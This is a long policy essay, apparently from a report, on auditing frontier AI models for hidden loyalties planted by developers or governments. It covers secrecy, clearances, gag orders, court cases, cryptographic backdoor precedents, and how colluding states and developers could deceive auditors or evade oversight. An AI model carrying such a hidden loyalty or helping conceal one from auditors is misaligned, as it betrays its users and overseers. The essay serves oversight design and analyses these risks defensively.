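Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that officials went through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies on 4 August.

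Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from leaks. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit suing for the framework's text, collected them in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026). The framework reportedly covers closed models whose capabilities could threaten national security and leaves out open ones. During the review, the model reportedly stays in a high-security environment that logs all access, and even the company's own employees can use it only under restrictions. If these reports are right, embedded evaluators might lose access in the last month before release.

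The government's tests measure whether a model can carry out cyberattacks (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*), so they probably wouldn't detect a loyalty. The review still matters to an auditor looking for one, because officials can ask for changes during it. Forlini reports that in June the government worked with Anthropic to strengthen the security of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before letting them back on the market. An auditor would need a record of what officials had asked for.

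Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy around the White House's AI framework "baffling". More than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish it (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). The Center for Democracy and Technology argued that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the administration nor the companies have to release the results or say who took part.

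The White House cited national security and the document's evolving nature as its reasons, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). An official also said the White House won't necessarily "broadcast" even unclassified material. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* offers a better defence. Its columnist thinks the framework's real use is to give the government a head start on new hacking capabilities, which any government would want to keep private.

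That would justify hiding the test results and the benchmark, which is the set of tests that decides which models the framework covers. A developer that knew the benchmark could train a model to score just below the threshold. But Protect Democracy points out that the executive order calls for classifying only the benchmark. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute makes the same distinction in The Daily Signal and sees "no good reason to hide how the program works". He is right, because knowing who reviews a model and what they can ask a company to change wouldn't help anyone cheat.

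The White House had still not released the framework by early November. It had reached an agreement with Protect Democracy in September but then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that, in a refusal dated 30 October, the government withheld all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages and including the seven-page framework.

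It relied on four exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act:

- Exemption 1 covers classified national-security information.
- Exemption 3 covers information that another law keeps confidential, in this case a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information.
- Exemption 4 covers confidential business information.
- Exemption 5 covers internal deliberations, the president's communications and legal advice.

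Twenty-eight of the records are messages telling AI companies which "trusted partners" may use a model before its release. The government says it drew those names from confidential customer lists. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether officials gave early access to a political ally.

Exemption 1 applies only to properly classified records, which is hard to reconcile with the official's earlier remark about unclassified material. The remark may have referred to only part of the framework, or officials may have classified it later. A judge can settle this by reading the withheld records in private, which the Act allows. Bot Mutiny found no ruling on the exemptions by 6 November.

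### Who may see classified evidence

A security clearance is an official decision that someone may see classified information. Before granting one, the government checks things like the person's finances, criminal record and foreign contacts. These checks are useful when the suspect is a foreign intelligence service, which might try to recruit the auditor too.

Requiring auditors to hold security clearances lets a government decide who is qualified to check it. In 1988 the US Supreme Court ruled, in *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, that nobody has a right to a clearance, and courts rarely question the reasons for a refusal. A government that wanted a lenient auditor could clear the candidates it preferred and delay the others.

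The government can withdraw a security clearance. In April 2025 President Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of the federal cybersecurity agency who had contradicted his claims about the 2020 election. The same memorandum suspended the clearances of people at SentinelOne, the security company where Krebs worked, until the government had reviewed them. An evaluator that earned much of its income from classified contracts would have to consider that risk before accusing the president's staff of wrongdoing.

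The Federation of American Scientists wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors of the classified tests. These centres already have cleared staff and secure buildings. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for money. They would be well suited to investigating a company's leaders, but they depend on the government as a commercial auditor depends on its client. Federal agencies would also keep the final decision.

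Foreign auditors have even less control over what they can examine. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them, according to a Politico report relayed in enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*. A senior American official said this was the policy for every new frontier model and that the government wanted to protect American systems first. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had not given the institute its Mythos 5.1 model, but said the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

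### The secret order to Apple

In January 2025 the British government reportedly ordered Apple to give it a way to read customers' encrypted iCloud backups, including those of people outside the UK. The order was a technical capability notice under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. The Washington Post revealed the order in February, and Apple soon stopped offering its strongest encryption to new customers in Britain. Neither Apple nor the government would confirm that the order existed.

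Under the Act, a company that receives such a notice may not disclose its existence or contents without a minister's permission. Apple told members of the US Congress that if it had received one, British law would bar it from telling them.

The ban also covers anyone "employed or engaged" for the purposes of the company's business. That might include an embedded evaluator, and a contract promising freedom to publish would not override the ban. In the earlier illustrative calculation, losing the freedom to publish weakens a clean report as evidence as much as losing candour does, so readers would learn almost nothing from the report even if the auditor was completely honest.

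The notices exist to help the authorities carry out surveillance, so it's doubtful that a minister could use one to order a developer to build a loyalty into a model. But if an auditor found unexplained code in a training pipeline and learned that a government had demanded it, a gag would prevent the auditor from publishing the explanation, and the auditor couldn't honestly call the code harmless.

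Government requests to a developer can go undisclosed even without a gag order. Protect Democracy's filing describes how OpenAI limited the release of new models in June at the US government's request, "without any public order". An auditor could ask a developer to declare all such requests, though only a law could make the developer answer.

Apple challenged the notice at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears complaints about surveillance. In April 2025 the judges refused the government's request to keep even the bare details of the case secret. American officials announced in August that Britain had dropped the demand, and in October British newspapers reported a new order limited to British users.

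Auditors could prepare for a gag order by stating in every report that no government order had restricted it. If the statement disappeared, readers would know to ask why. It's unclear whether a British court would treat the omission as an illegal disclosure, so lawmakers should give auditors a clear right to include the statement.

### Overseers who already work in secret

Some overseers already have the right to read secret files. The three below show how governments have tried to make secret oversight independent, though none of them has the job of auditing a developer's training pipeline.

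| | UK Investigatory Powers Commissioner | US inspectors general | US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can see | Files and systems of the agencies and police forces that use surveillance powers | Their own agency's records; they can also subpoena documents from companies | Executive-branch records relevant to counter-terrorism |
| Whom it tells | The prime minister, who publishes an annual report and can leave out sensitive parts | The head of the agency and Congress | The president, Congress and, where possible, the public |
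| Who can remove its members | The prime minister with the approval of both Houses of Parliament, or alone on a few grounds such as a prison sentence | Usually the president, after giving Congress 30 days' notice and reasons | The president; the law doesn't mention removal |

The British commissioner is a current or former senior judge and has the strongest protection against dismissal. A judge in the commissioner's office must also approve every technical capability notice, a type of secret order, before it is issued, so a judge should have examined the order to Apple before the company received it. This advance review is a real safeguard, but the public still learned about the order from a leak.

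American law protected inspectors general less than its text suggested. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Defense Department's, without giving Congress the required notice. A federal judge ruled in September that he had broken the law, but she didn't reinstate them, partly because he could have given the notice and dismissed them again.

In January 2025, President Trump dismissed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. This left one member on a board that needs three for a quorum. In May a judge found two of the dismissals unlawful, but an appeals court suspended the ruling. An AI auditor with full access to classified files would be just as vulnerable if the president could dismiss its directors.

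### Whether cleared auditors are enough

There are good reasons to keep parts of an audit secret. A report might describe an unfixed security hole, or reveal how an intelligence service learned that a foreign government had recruited an engineer. Even the conclusion can be sensitive for a while, since an enemy who learned that a military model had a hidden loyalty would know the model was unreliable.

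A cleared auditor who reports to legislators or judges answers most of these concerns, because the details can stay in a secure room while someone outside the agency learns the conclusion. Members of Congress and federal judges don't need clearances, so the president can't disqualify them by revoking one. (This is part of the appeal of using the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress.)

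The executive branch can still delay the information. In May 2025 an intelligence official made a complaint about Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that a dispute over how to share the complaint with Congress was holding it up. Gabbard's office called the complaint baseless, which may be true, but Congress had waited about eight months to find out. An auditor should be able to deliver a finding directly to Congress, without asking the agency that the finding concerns.

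Legislators may also be unable to tell the public what they know. In 2021 Senators Ron Wyden and Martin Heinrich wrote to the heads of American intelligence, and the CIA later released a redacted version of their letter. The Department of Justice's *Project Priv Surveillance Accountability Inc v ODNI* (2025) describes a lawsuit in which the government was still withholding parts of the letter. Congress can still act on a secret finding by holding closed hearings or cutting off money, if its majority is willing. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers that month and that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies. A majority from the president's own party might be less willing to act, so the auditor should report to senior members of both parties.

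Judges have a better record of testing claims about national security. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin overturned the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) explains that she accepted the government deserves deference on security, then checked its claims against the record. The government's whole technical case was a four-page memo, written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. In the memo, officials assumed that Anthropic kept backdoor access to its models after deployment, a claim the government later abandoned.

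The case reached a judge because Anthropic knew about the decision and could sue. When a gag hides an order, the developer may be the only one able to challenge it, and it wouldn't want to if it had agreed to plant a loyalty. The auditor therefore needs its own right to go to court. A judge could then decide which details must stay secret and set a date for publishing the rest.

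## When the government is the suspected party

A government can protect a secret loyalty by classifying the evidence, and it can encourage one through its power over a developer's business. The Foundation for American Innovation is mainly concerned with that power, and in its commentary it argues for an evaluator outside the executive branch.

### The case for an outside evaluator

According to the commentary, the Commerce Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the military's technical teams would all want to find out if a model secretly favoured its developer or a foreign state. They would have much less reason to check whether it favoured the president, because they work for him. Even a narrow bias could do serious damage. For example, an intelligence agency's model might overlook evidence that incriminated whoever it favoured.

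Developers also have reason to please the executive branch without being asked. It awards contracts, grants export licences, enforces antitrust law and controls the security authorisations that determine which products agencies may buy.

According to the Foundation, testing makes this worse because the access that lets officials check a model for hidden loyalties also lets them shape its behaviour. If a developer's government business depends on passing a test, the developer will adjust the model until it passes, and the testers' preferences will become part of the model.

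The Foundation wants Congress to set up an evaluator in the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, or in a new body with similar protection from the president. The evaluator would have a legal right to test the models that government offices use, including ordinary commercial ones. It would report to Congress and, where possible, to the public. In another version of the essay, Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman suggest reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, an advisory body that Congress stopped funding in 1995.

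Nonprofits could start sooner by testing commercial models, which congressional staff also use. Once such tests were routine, people would notice if officials tried to stop them. The Foundation thinks developers might welcome the tests, because a company could tell an official who wanted a backdoor that auditors would find it. That claim would be an exaggeration today, given how often auditors fail in the games described earlier.

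### How well the premises hold up

Most of the essay's facts are right. It mentions four Pentagon agreements with AI companies, each worth up to $200 million. In Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) confirms the figure for Anthropic.

The essay also says that the only team to fail in Anthropic's auditing game was the one that could only query the model. One failed team is weak evidence, but Forethought reports that black-box audits also missed the narrow loyalties that Lamerton and Roger trained into Qwen-2.5.

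Some of the essay's other premises are weaker. It claims that every institution positioned to evaluate frontier models is in the executive branch. But UK AISI already tests these models, and METR and Apollo now have staff inside American developers, although none of these bodies has announced a search for loyalty to the president. The essay also cites a 2023 executive order as proof that the government can compel access to models. That order required developers to report safety test results, which is much less than giving access to a model, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

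The executive branch also has some incentive to look for hidden loyalties in AI models, because it contains rival departments and career staff, and because each president inherits models from the last one. A new administration would be very keen to find a loyalty to its predecessor, though it might take office years too late.

The claim about access combines two powers, inspecting a model and influencing how it behaves. An auditor who can read a model's weights and records can't necessarily change them, but an auditor who decides whether the model passes can influence how the developer trains it. In China, rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Regulators test models' answers before public release, and developers train their models to give acceptable ones. Any body that approved models would gain this influence, including one that worked for Congress. Publishing a log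 of every change the auditor requested would at least let others see how it used that influence.

A president might not need a secret loyalty. Forethought imagines a popular president who openly demands that government AI put presidential directives first, with only minimal legal checks. An auditor could easily find this loyalty by reading the model's spec, but Congress, the courts or the public would have to stop it.

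### Government pressure in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) argues that built-in ideology can distort a model's output, and singles out diversity, equity and inclusion. The president's budget office, OMB, followed in December with *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which tells agencies that models must acknowledge uncertainty and be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". According to Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025), the guidance doesn't bind national-security systems, although it encourages agencies to follow it there too.

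As written, these rules forbid developers from making a model loyal to the president. ETO AGORA's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* summarises the order as requiring developers not to intentionally encode partisan judgements. But the agencies that enforce it work for the president, and he opposes the ideology it singles out. A developer could reasonably expect officials to look harder for bias towards that ideology than for bias towards the president.

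In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, came closer to demanding better treatment for a named politician. He wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. Bailey said such answers could mislead consumers, and he demanded internal records.

The harshest documented pressure came in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over autonomous weapons and surveillance. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he threatened either to label the company a supply-chain risk or to declare it essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without its restrictions.

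The government said it was worried about sabotage, and its four-page memo warned that Claude might contain "hidden biases or backdoors". The court noted that the Pentagon tests each new Claude model before using it, and that nothing in the record explained why those tests couldn't find hidden biases. It ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against a critic. Officials can therefore use fear of hidden objectives against a developer without evidence, and an independent audit could help an innocent developer respond.

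Judge Lin's August ruling didn't end the dispute, because the Pentagon had also excluded Anthropic under a broader 2018 procurement law. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that exclusion 2–1, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports. The majority decided that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without a bad motive, and that training a new version of Claude counts as manipulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

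The government has a serious argument, because a commander needs to know what a model will do. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the Pentagon feared people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of a critical tool.

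However, the appeals court's reading also gives an administration a way to influence training. If a developer trained a model to question orders from the executive branch, officials could argue that this made the model unreliable and exclude it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

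Civilian agencies nearly got similar terms. Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) describes a March draft from the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, that would have let agencies use contractors' AI for any "lawful Government purpose". The GSA backed away from this in its next draft, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

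No public evidence shows that American officials asked a developer to plant a secret loyalty. Officials applied most of the documented pressure openly, which is why courts and contractors could challenge it.

### Dual_EC_DRBG

Governments have secretly weakened technical products before. Encryption relies on unpredictable random numbers, because anyone who can predict them may be able to work out the keys. In 2006 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), now CAISI's parent body, approved four random-number generators. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA and was about a thousand times slower than the others.

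The generator uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. The standard listed both points but didn't explain where Q came from. At each step the generator holds a secret number s. It outputs most of x(sQ) and then replaces s with x(sP), where x means a point's horizontal coordinate. Now suppose somebody knows a number d for which P = dQ. They can calculate:

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

This gives them the next secret number, so they can predict everything the generator produces from then on. The generator drops 16 bits from each output, but that leaves only 65,536 possibilities to try.

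Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft explained the problem in a short talk at a cryptography conference in August 2007. They had chosen their own Q so that they knew d, and found that 32 bytes of output were enough to recover the secret number. They were careful not to accuse NIST of planting a backdoor. Nobody can feasibly calculate d from P and Q, so they could prove that a key to the generator might exist but not that anyone had kept it.

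Three years earlier, John Kelsey of NIST had emailed Don Johnson, a cryptographer involved in the standard, to ask where the point Q came from. Johnson replied that the NSA had rejected a more transparent way of choosing it and that he wasn't allowed to discuss this publicly. NIST released the emails only after the scandal.

NIST kept the generator in its standard after the 2007 talk. In September 2013 The New York Times reported that NSA memos leaked by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. Within days NIST advised people to stop using the generator, and in April 2014 it removed the generator from its draft standard. Reuters had meanwhile reported that the NSA paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the generator the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products.

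In 2014 an outside panel told NIST to hire more cryptographers so that it could assess the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. NIST then revised its procedures to make its work on standards more open, but it still consults the NSA.

Shumow and Ferguson could speak up because the standard was public and they didn't work for the agencies behind it. Kelsey had better access but was less independent. Shumow and Ferguson couldn't prove intent, which took a leak of classified documents six years later. An AI auditor might be in the same position, able to show that a piece of training code could create a loyalty but unable to prove why somebody wrote it.

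Other people can also exploit a planted weakness. In December 2015 the network-equipment company Juniper announced that it had found unauthorised code in its products. Researchers worked out that Juniper had been using Dual_EC_DRBG with its own Q, which intruders had replaced with a different one in 2012. A foreign intelligence service could similarly take over a loyalty that a home government had planted in a model.

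### Crypto AG

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. Switzerland's neutrality helped the company win customers who would not have trusted an American supplier. In 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought the company for about $5.75 million and used a Liechtenstein law firm to hide their ownership. The agencies sold machines with weaknesses that let them read customers' messages. The BND gave up its ownership in the early 1990s, but the CIA remained an owner until 2018. The Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF revealed the details in February 2020, using internal histories from both agencies.

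Customers could test Crypto AG's machines, but the weaknesses were hard to find because the NSA had helped design algorithms whose output looked random but repeated sooner than it should. Customers who became suspicious often asked the company for an explanation. After the Falklands War in 1982, Argentina suspected that someone had broken its codes. Kjell-Ove Widman, a mathematician who advised the company and secretly worked with Western intelligence, flew to Buenos Aires and persuaded officials that their main machine was still secure.

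Some of the company's engineers noticed the flaws because they worked on the designs. Peter Frutiger apparently fixed Syria's machines without permission, and the chief executive dismissed him in 1977 after the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syrian messages. Mengia Caflisch, hired a year later, designed a stronger algorithm, but managers stopped using it after about 50 machines had shipped. Both engineers had the skill and access to find the flaws, but they reported to people who wanted the flaws to remain.

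Hans Bühler, a Crypto AG salesman, had less technical knowledge but was eventually freer to speak. Iran arrested him in 1992 and held him for nine months. The company paid $1 million for his release and then dismissed him. He took his suspicions to journalists. Swiss police investigated in the 1990s but found no proof.

In November 2020 a Swiss parliamentary committee reported that the country's intelligence service had known since 1993 that foreign agencies owned the encryption company Crypto AG. The service kept quiet and benefited from the arrangement. An AI auditor in a neutral country could have the same problem, so anyone relying on it should ask who ultimately owns and funds it, and what its government gains by staying silent.

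### The Huawei evaluation centre

Britain had the opposite concern about Huawei, the Chinese company that supplied much of Britain's telephone network. In 2010 Huawei opened an evaluation centre in Banbury, near Oxford, where staff with British security clearances could inspect the company's source code. Huawei owned the centre and paid for it.

In 2013 a parliamentary committee criticised the arrangement because Huawei seemed to be policing itself. The government responded by creating an oversight board, chaired by a senior official from GCHQ, with members from government, British telecoms companies and Huawei. The board reported each year to Britain's National Security Adviser, and an accounting firm checked whether Huawei's headquarters was interfering with the centre.

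The reports were blunt. In 2018 the board said it could give only "limited assurance" that Britain had managed the risks. In 2019 it described one product that contained 70 full copies of four versions of the same security software, some old and vulnerable. The board also said the National Cyber Security Centre did not believe Chinese state interference had caused the defects.

That finding didn't rule out a backdoor, since backdoors are easier to hide in sloppy code. The centre also struggled to confirm that the code it inspected matched the software running on British networks, because Huawei couldn't reliably rebuild identical software from the same source. An AI auditor would have a similar problem if a developer couldn't connect its training records to the released weights.

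In July 2020 the British government ordered telecoms companies to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The centre hadn't found a Chinese backdoor. American sanctions had cut Huawei off from its usual chips, and British officials doubted they could assess products made with replacements.

Huawei funded the centre, but the centre's report was still critical, mainly because a government-led board controlled its conclusions. Huawei also had reason to accept the criticism because it wanted to keep selling in Britain. The centre would have been a poor judge of equipment suspected of serving the British government, because its staff needed British clearances and its board answered to that government.

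### Auditors against their own government

None of the candidates for auditing a model loyal to the US executive branch is safe from interference.

| Candidate | How the executive could block it | How the executive could pressure it | How the executive could deceive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO or another legislative body | Withhold intelligence records | Encourage allies in Congress to cut its budget | Show it a different version of the model |
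| Courts | Claim that the evidence is a state secret | Delay cases and attack rulings; judges keep their jobs | Submit misleading statements |
| Private nonprofits | Deny clearances or impose gag orders | Threaten their tax status or donors | Use a classified version they can't examine |
| Foreign institutes | Tell developers not to share models | Threaten to withhold intelligence | Have the developer send clean records |
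| International teams | Refuse visas and entry | Withhold money and lobby other members | Declare only harmless training runs |

The GAO is the best existing base for a public auditor. Its head, the comptroller general, serves a single 15-year term, and only Congress can remove him or her. The GAO has thousands of staff and long experience examining weapons programmes. However, the president nominates the comptroller general, and the last full term ended in December 2025, so a president under suspicion could choose who runs the audit if the Senate agreed.

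The GAO's powers are weakest over intelligence, the area that matters most. By law, it cannot sue for records about activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. The president or the budget director can also block a lawsuit over some internal records by certifying that disclosure would substantially impair the government's work. Under rules from 2011, intelligence agencies are supposed to cooperate with the GAO but can still withhold information about sources and methods.

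Even outside intelligence, the GAO can have difficulty getting records. In 2002 it sued Vice President Dick Cheney for records of meetings about energy policy, but a federal judge dismissed the case and the GAO didn't appeal. The GAO can examine some records that relate to federal contracts, but it has no general right to a developer's weights and training data. The Foundation's proposal would therefore need a law that explicitly gave the new evaluator those rights, and the president could veto that law.

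The auditor's dependence on Congress for funding is another weakness. In 2025 a House committee proposed cutting the GAO's budget by about half, although Congress didn't adopt the cut. A legislature controlled by the president's party could defund the auditor without any order from the White House. The majority party could also pressure the auditor to look only for loyalties to the party's opponents. Several years of guaranteed funding and a board with members from both parties would help.

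Courts are harder to intimidate, but they can't start an investigation and they depend on what the government tells them. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the widows of three civilians killed in a military plane crash asked to see the accident report. The Supreme Court accepted the Air Force's claim of secrecy without reading the report, which became public decades later. It described poor maintenance and contained little about secret equipment. A judge who read the evidence privately could avoid that mistake, but would need a technical expert whom the government hadn't chosen. Outcomes also depend heavily on the statute, as the two Anthropic rulings show. In the appeals case, Steptoe explains, the judges resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was involved.

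Private nonprofits can work inside a developer without joining the executive branch. They might find a loyalty that the developer had trained into a government model on the developer's own computers, but they probably wouldn't see how an agency later used the model. Even Anthropic can't read the Pentagon's prompts to Claude, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The government can also threaten a nonprofit's tax exemption, as President Trump did with Harvard University in 2025. Losing the exemption would make donations to the nonprofit more expensive.

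A foreign institute doesn't answer to the American president, but its government may need American help. Britain relies heavily on American intelligence, so its ministers might hesitate to publish an accusation against the White House. An institute in a rival state would hesitate less, but Americans would have good reason to doubt its findings. International teams could balance these interests, but they would need the suspected government's permission to enter, as nuclear inspectors do.

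A nonprofit with full access to the training pipeline could start looking soonest for loyalties planted at a developer. If an agency added the loyalties later, only a body with legal access to classified systems could see the evidence. The GAO is therefore worth strengthening, even though the president would have several ways to obstruct it.

### When the suspect is a foreign government

The home institute is a much better auditor when the suspected beneficiary is a foreign government. Its own government has a motive to find the loyalty, may have intelligence that would help, and can arrest the culprit or ban the model. If the suspect were China, CAISI's published work on Chinese models would also give it relevant experience.

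The home institute still needs some supervision, because its government might exaggerate a finding to protect local companies from foreign competition. When anyone can download the suspect model, researchers elsewhere can repeat the tests. The British report on Huawei is an encouraging precedent. The government had doubts about the supplier, but it published the conclusion that bad engineering had caused the defects, which didn't support the worst suspicion.

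Secrecy could be a bigger problem than exaggeration. An intelligence agency that finds a foreign loyalty in a model may prefer to leave it in place and feed the model false information. It might also stay silent to protect an ally or to use the weakness itself. The law could let the agency delay a warning for a fixed period while someone outside it checks whether the delay is justified. Without a deadline, hospitals or companies could keep using a compromised model for years.

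Most countries buy their frontier models from abroad, so for them the suspected government, the American one, is foreign. A British ministry that uses Claude or ChatGPT has the same reason to check it as Britain had to check Huawei's code. UK AISI, as the home institute, would have good reason to look but no power to demand the evidence. Britain could copy the Huawei arrangement and require developers to open a secure inspection centre before they sell to sensitive departments. A large developer might refuse to show its training data to win one country's business, and the American government could forbid the disclosure.

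### When the state and the developer collude

An audit is hardest when the government wants a model to be secretly loyal to it and the developer agrees to build that in. The developer can give auditors false records while the government uses clearances and gag orders to keep other people quiet. Crypto AG worked this way for decades, because intelligence agencies owned the company and a few of its managers knew.

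Collusion still requires people, any of whom might reveal it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 people know about a secret loyalty and each has an independent 3% chance of revealing it in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 46%. If AI does most of the work and only three people know, the chance is 9%. Automation could therefore remove the witnesses an auditor needs most, even if the auditor's testing tools improve.

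AI whistleblowers have limited protection. California's 2025 law on frontier developers protects certain safety staff who report dangers to the state's attorney general, who doesn't work for the president. But the law mainly covers catastrophes, such as an AI system helping to cause mass deaths, and an AI system's hidden political loyalty might not qualify. A data engineer who found the evidence might not be among the protected staff either. Employees who reveal classified information take a much greater risk. The United States charged Snowden under the Espionage Act, and he has lived in Russia since 2013.

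Lawmakers could protect any employee, contractor or auditor who tells Congress, a court or a state attorney general about a suspected secret loyalty. That person would also need a lawyer with the right clearance and a way to submit records without going through the developer. Whoever receives the report should check it against other evidence, because an angry employee could lie and a foreign intelligence service could supply forged documents.

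Records held abroad could help the auditor check such a claim. During training, a developer could send custodians in other countries hashes of its data, code, instructions and checkpoints, which would reveal almost nothing about the files. If a whistleblower produced an instruction to favour the president, a matching hash would prove that the instruction existed when the developer deposited the hash.

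Hashes can't recover destroyed records, so the custodians would also need encrypted copies of the most important files. They could divide the decryption key into five parts and require any three to open the archive. A government that controlled one custodian couldn't open it, and neither could two dishonest custodians working together. The custodians would have to be independent of the developer, because a 2018 law lets American authorities order a company under their jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, even data stored abroad.

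A colluding developer could still deposit false records from the beginning. Frequent deposits would make this harder, because the developer would have to invent a consistent history while training was under way. An auditor could later repeat a short stretch of training between two checkpoints and check whether the result was close to the recorded one. But small differences are normal, so the auditor might not notice if the records left out a few poisoned examples.

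An archive abroad could also outlast the government under suspicion. A president who planted a loyalty in a model would risk a successor releasing the records or a former employee identifying the right file. That risk could deter a president who expected to leave office, but probably not one who planned to use the loyalty to stay in office.

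## Dividing the audit among several bodies

Every kind of auditor is weak against at least one suspect, so it makes sense to use several kinds. But extra auditors help only if they fail for different reasons. For example, three teams are little better than one if the same executive can cut off access for all of them.

### Three auditors with a common cause of failure

In the single-auditor calculation, a skilled and candid auditor had a 0.39 chance of getting the news of a real loyalty to the public. Suppose three such auditors examine the same model and their failures are unrelated. Each has a 0.61 chance of failing, so:

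chance that all three fail = 0.61 × 0.61 × 0.61 = 0.23

chance that at least one reports = 1 − 0.23 = 0.77

Three clean reports would lower an observer's suspicion from 5% to 1.2%, whereas one lowers it to 3.1%.

Now suppose that a single event, such as the developer's refusal to grant access or a gag order, silences all three auditors 40% of the time. To keep the comparison fair, each auditor still reports 39% of real loyalties overall, so it must do better in the remaining 60% of cases:

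chance that each reports when nothing silences them = 0.39 / 0.6 = 0.65

chance that all three fail anyway = 0.35 × 0.35 × 0.35 = 0.043

chance that at least one reports = 0.6 × (1 − 0.043) = 0.57

Suspicion after three clean reports is now 2.2%. A fourth auditor would raise the chance of detection only from 0.57 to 0.59, and no number of auditors could raise it above 0.6. If the common cause occurred only 10% of the time and each auditor's overall chance stayed the same, three auditors would reach 0.74. Spending money to remove a shared weakness is therefore likely to do more good than hiring another team.

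Reliability engineers use the same model for backup systems that fail together. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) applies it to audits of AI agents. It gives the chance that a fault escapes k auditors as γ + (1 − γ)qᵏ, where γ is the chance of a common failure and q is the chance that each auditor misses the fault otherwise. The paper also cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 programs, written separately to one specification, failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Later theorists explained this result by the fact that some inputs are hard for everybody. Auditors with no ties to one another could likewise all miss the same well-hidden loyalty.

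AI tools make this worse, because auditors increasingly rely on AI agents to read transcripts and data. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent votes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models from the same developer make more similar mistakes, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. Audit teams should use models from different developers, preferably excluding the developer being audited, but this precaution may become less effective as models improve.

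More auditors also raise more false alarms. Suppose each of the three independent auditors wrongly accuses 1% of innocent models. Among 10,000 models, of which 500 have a hidden loyalty, at least one auditor would accuse 387 guilty models and 282 innocent ones. About 58% of the accused models would be guilty, compared with about 67% for a single auditor. A second team should therefore check any accusation quickly, but shouldn't have the power to suppress it.

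### Matching auditors to suspects

In the table, "home government" means the government of the country where the developer is based. The entries describe the auditors as of early December 2026.

| Auditor | Rogue employee | Company leadership | Home government | Foreign government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
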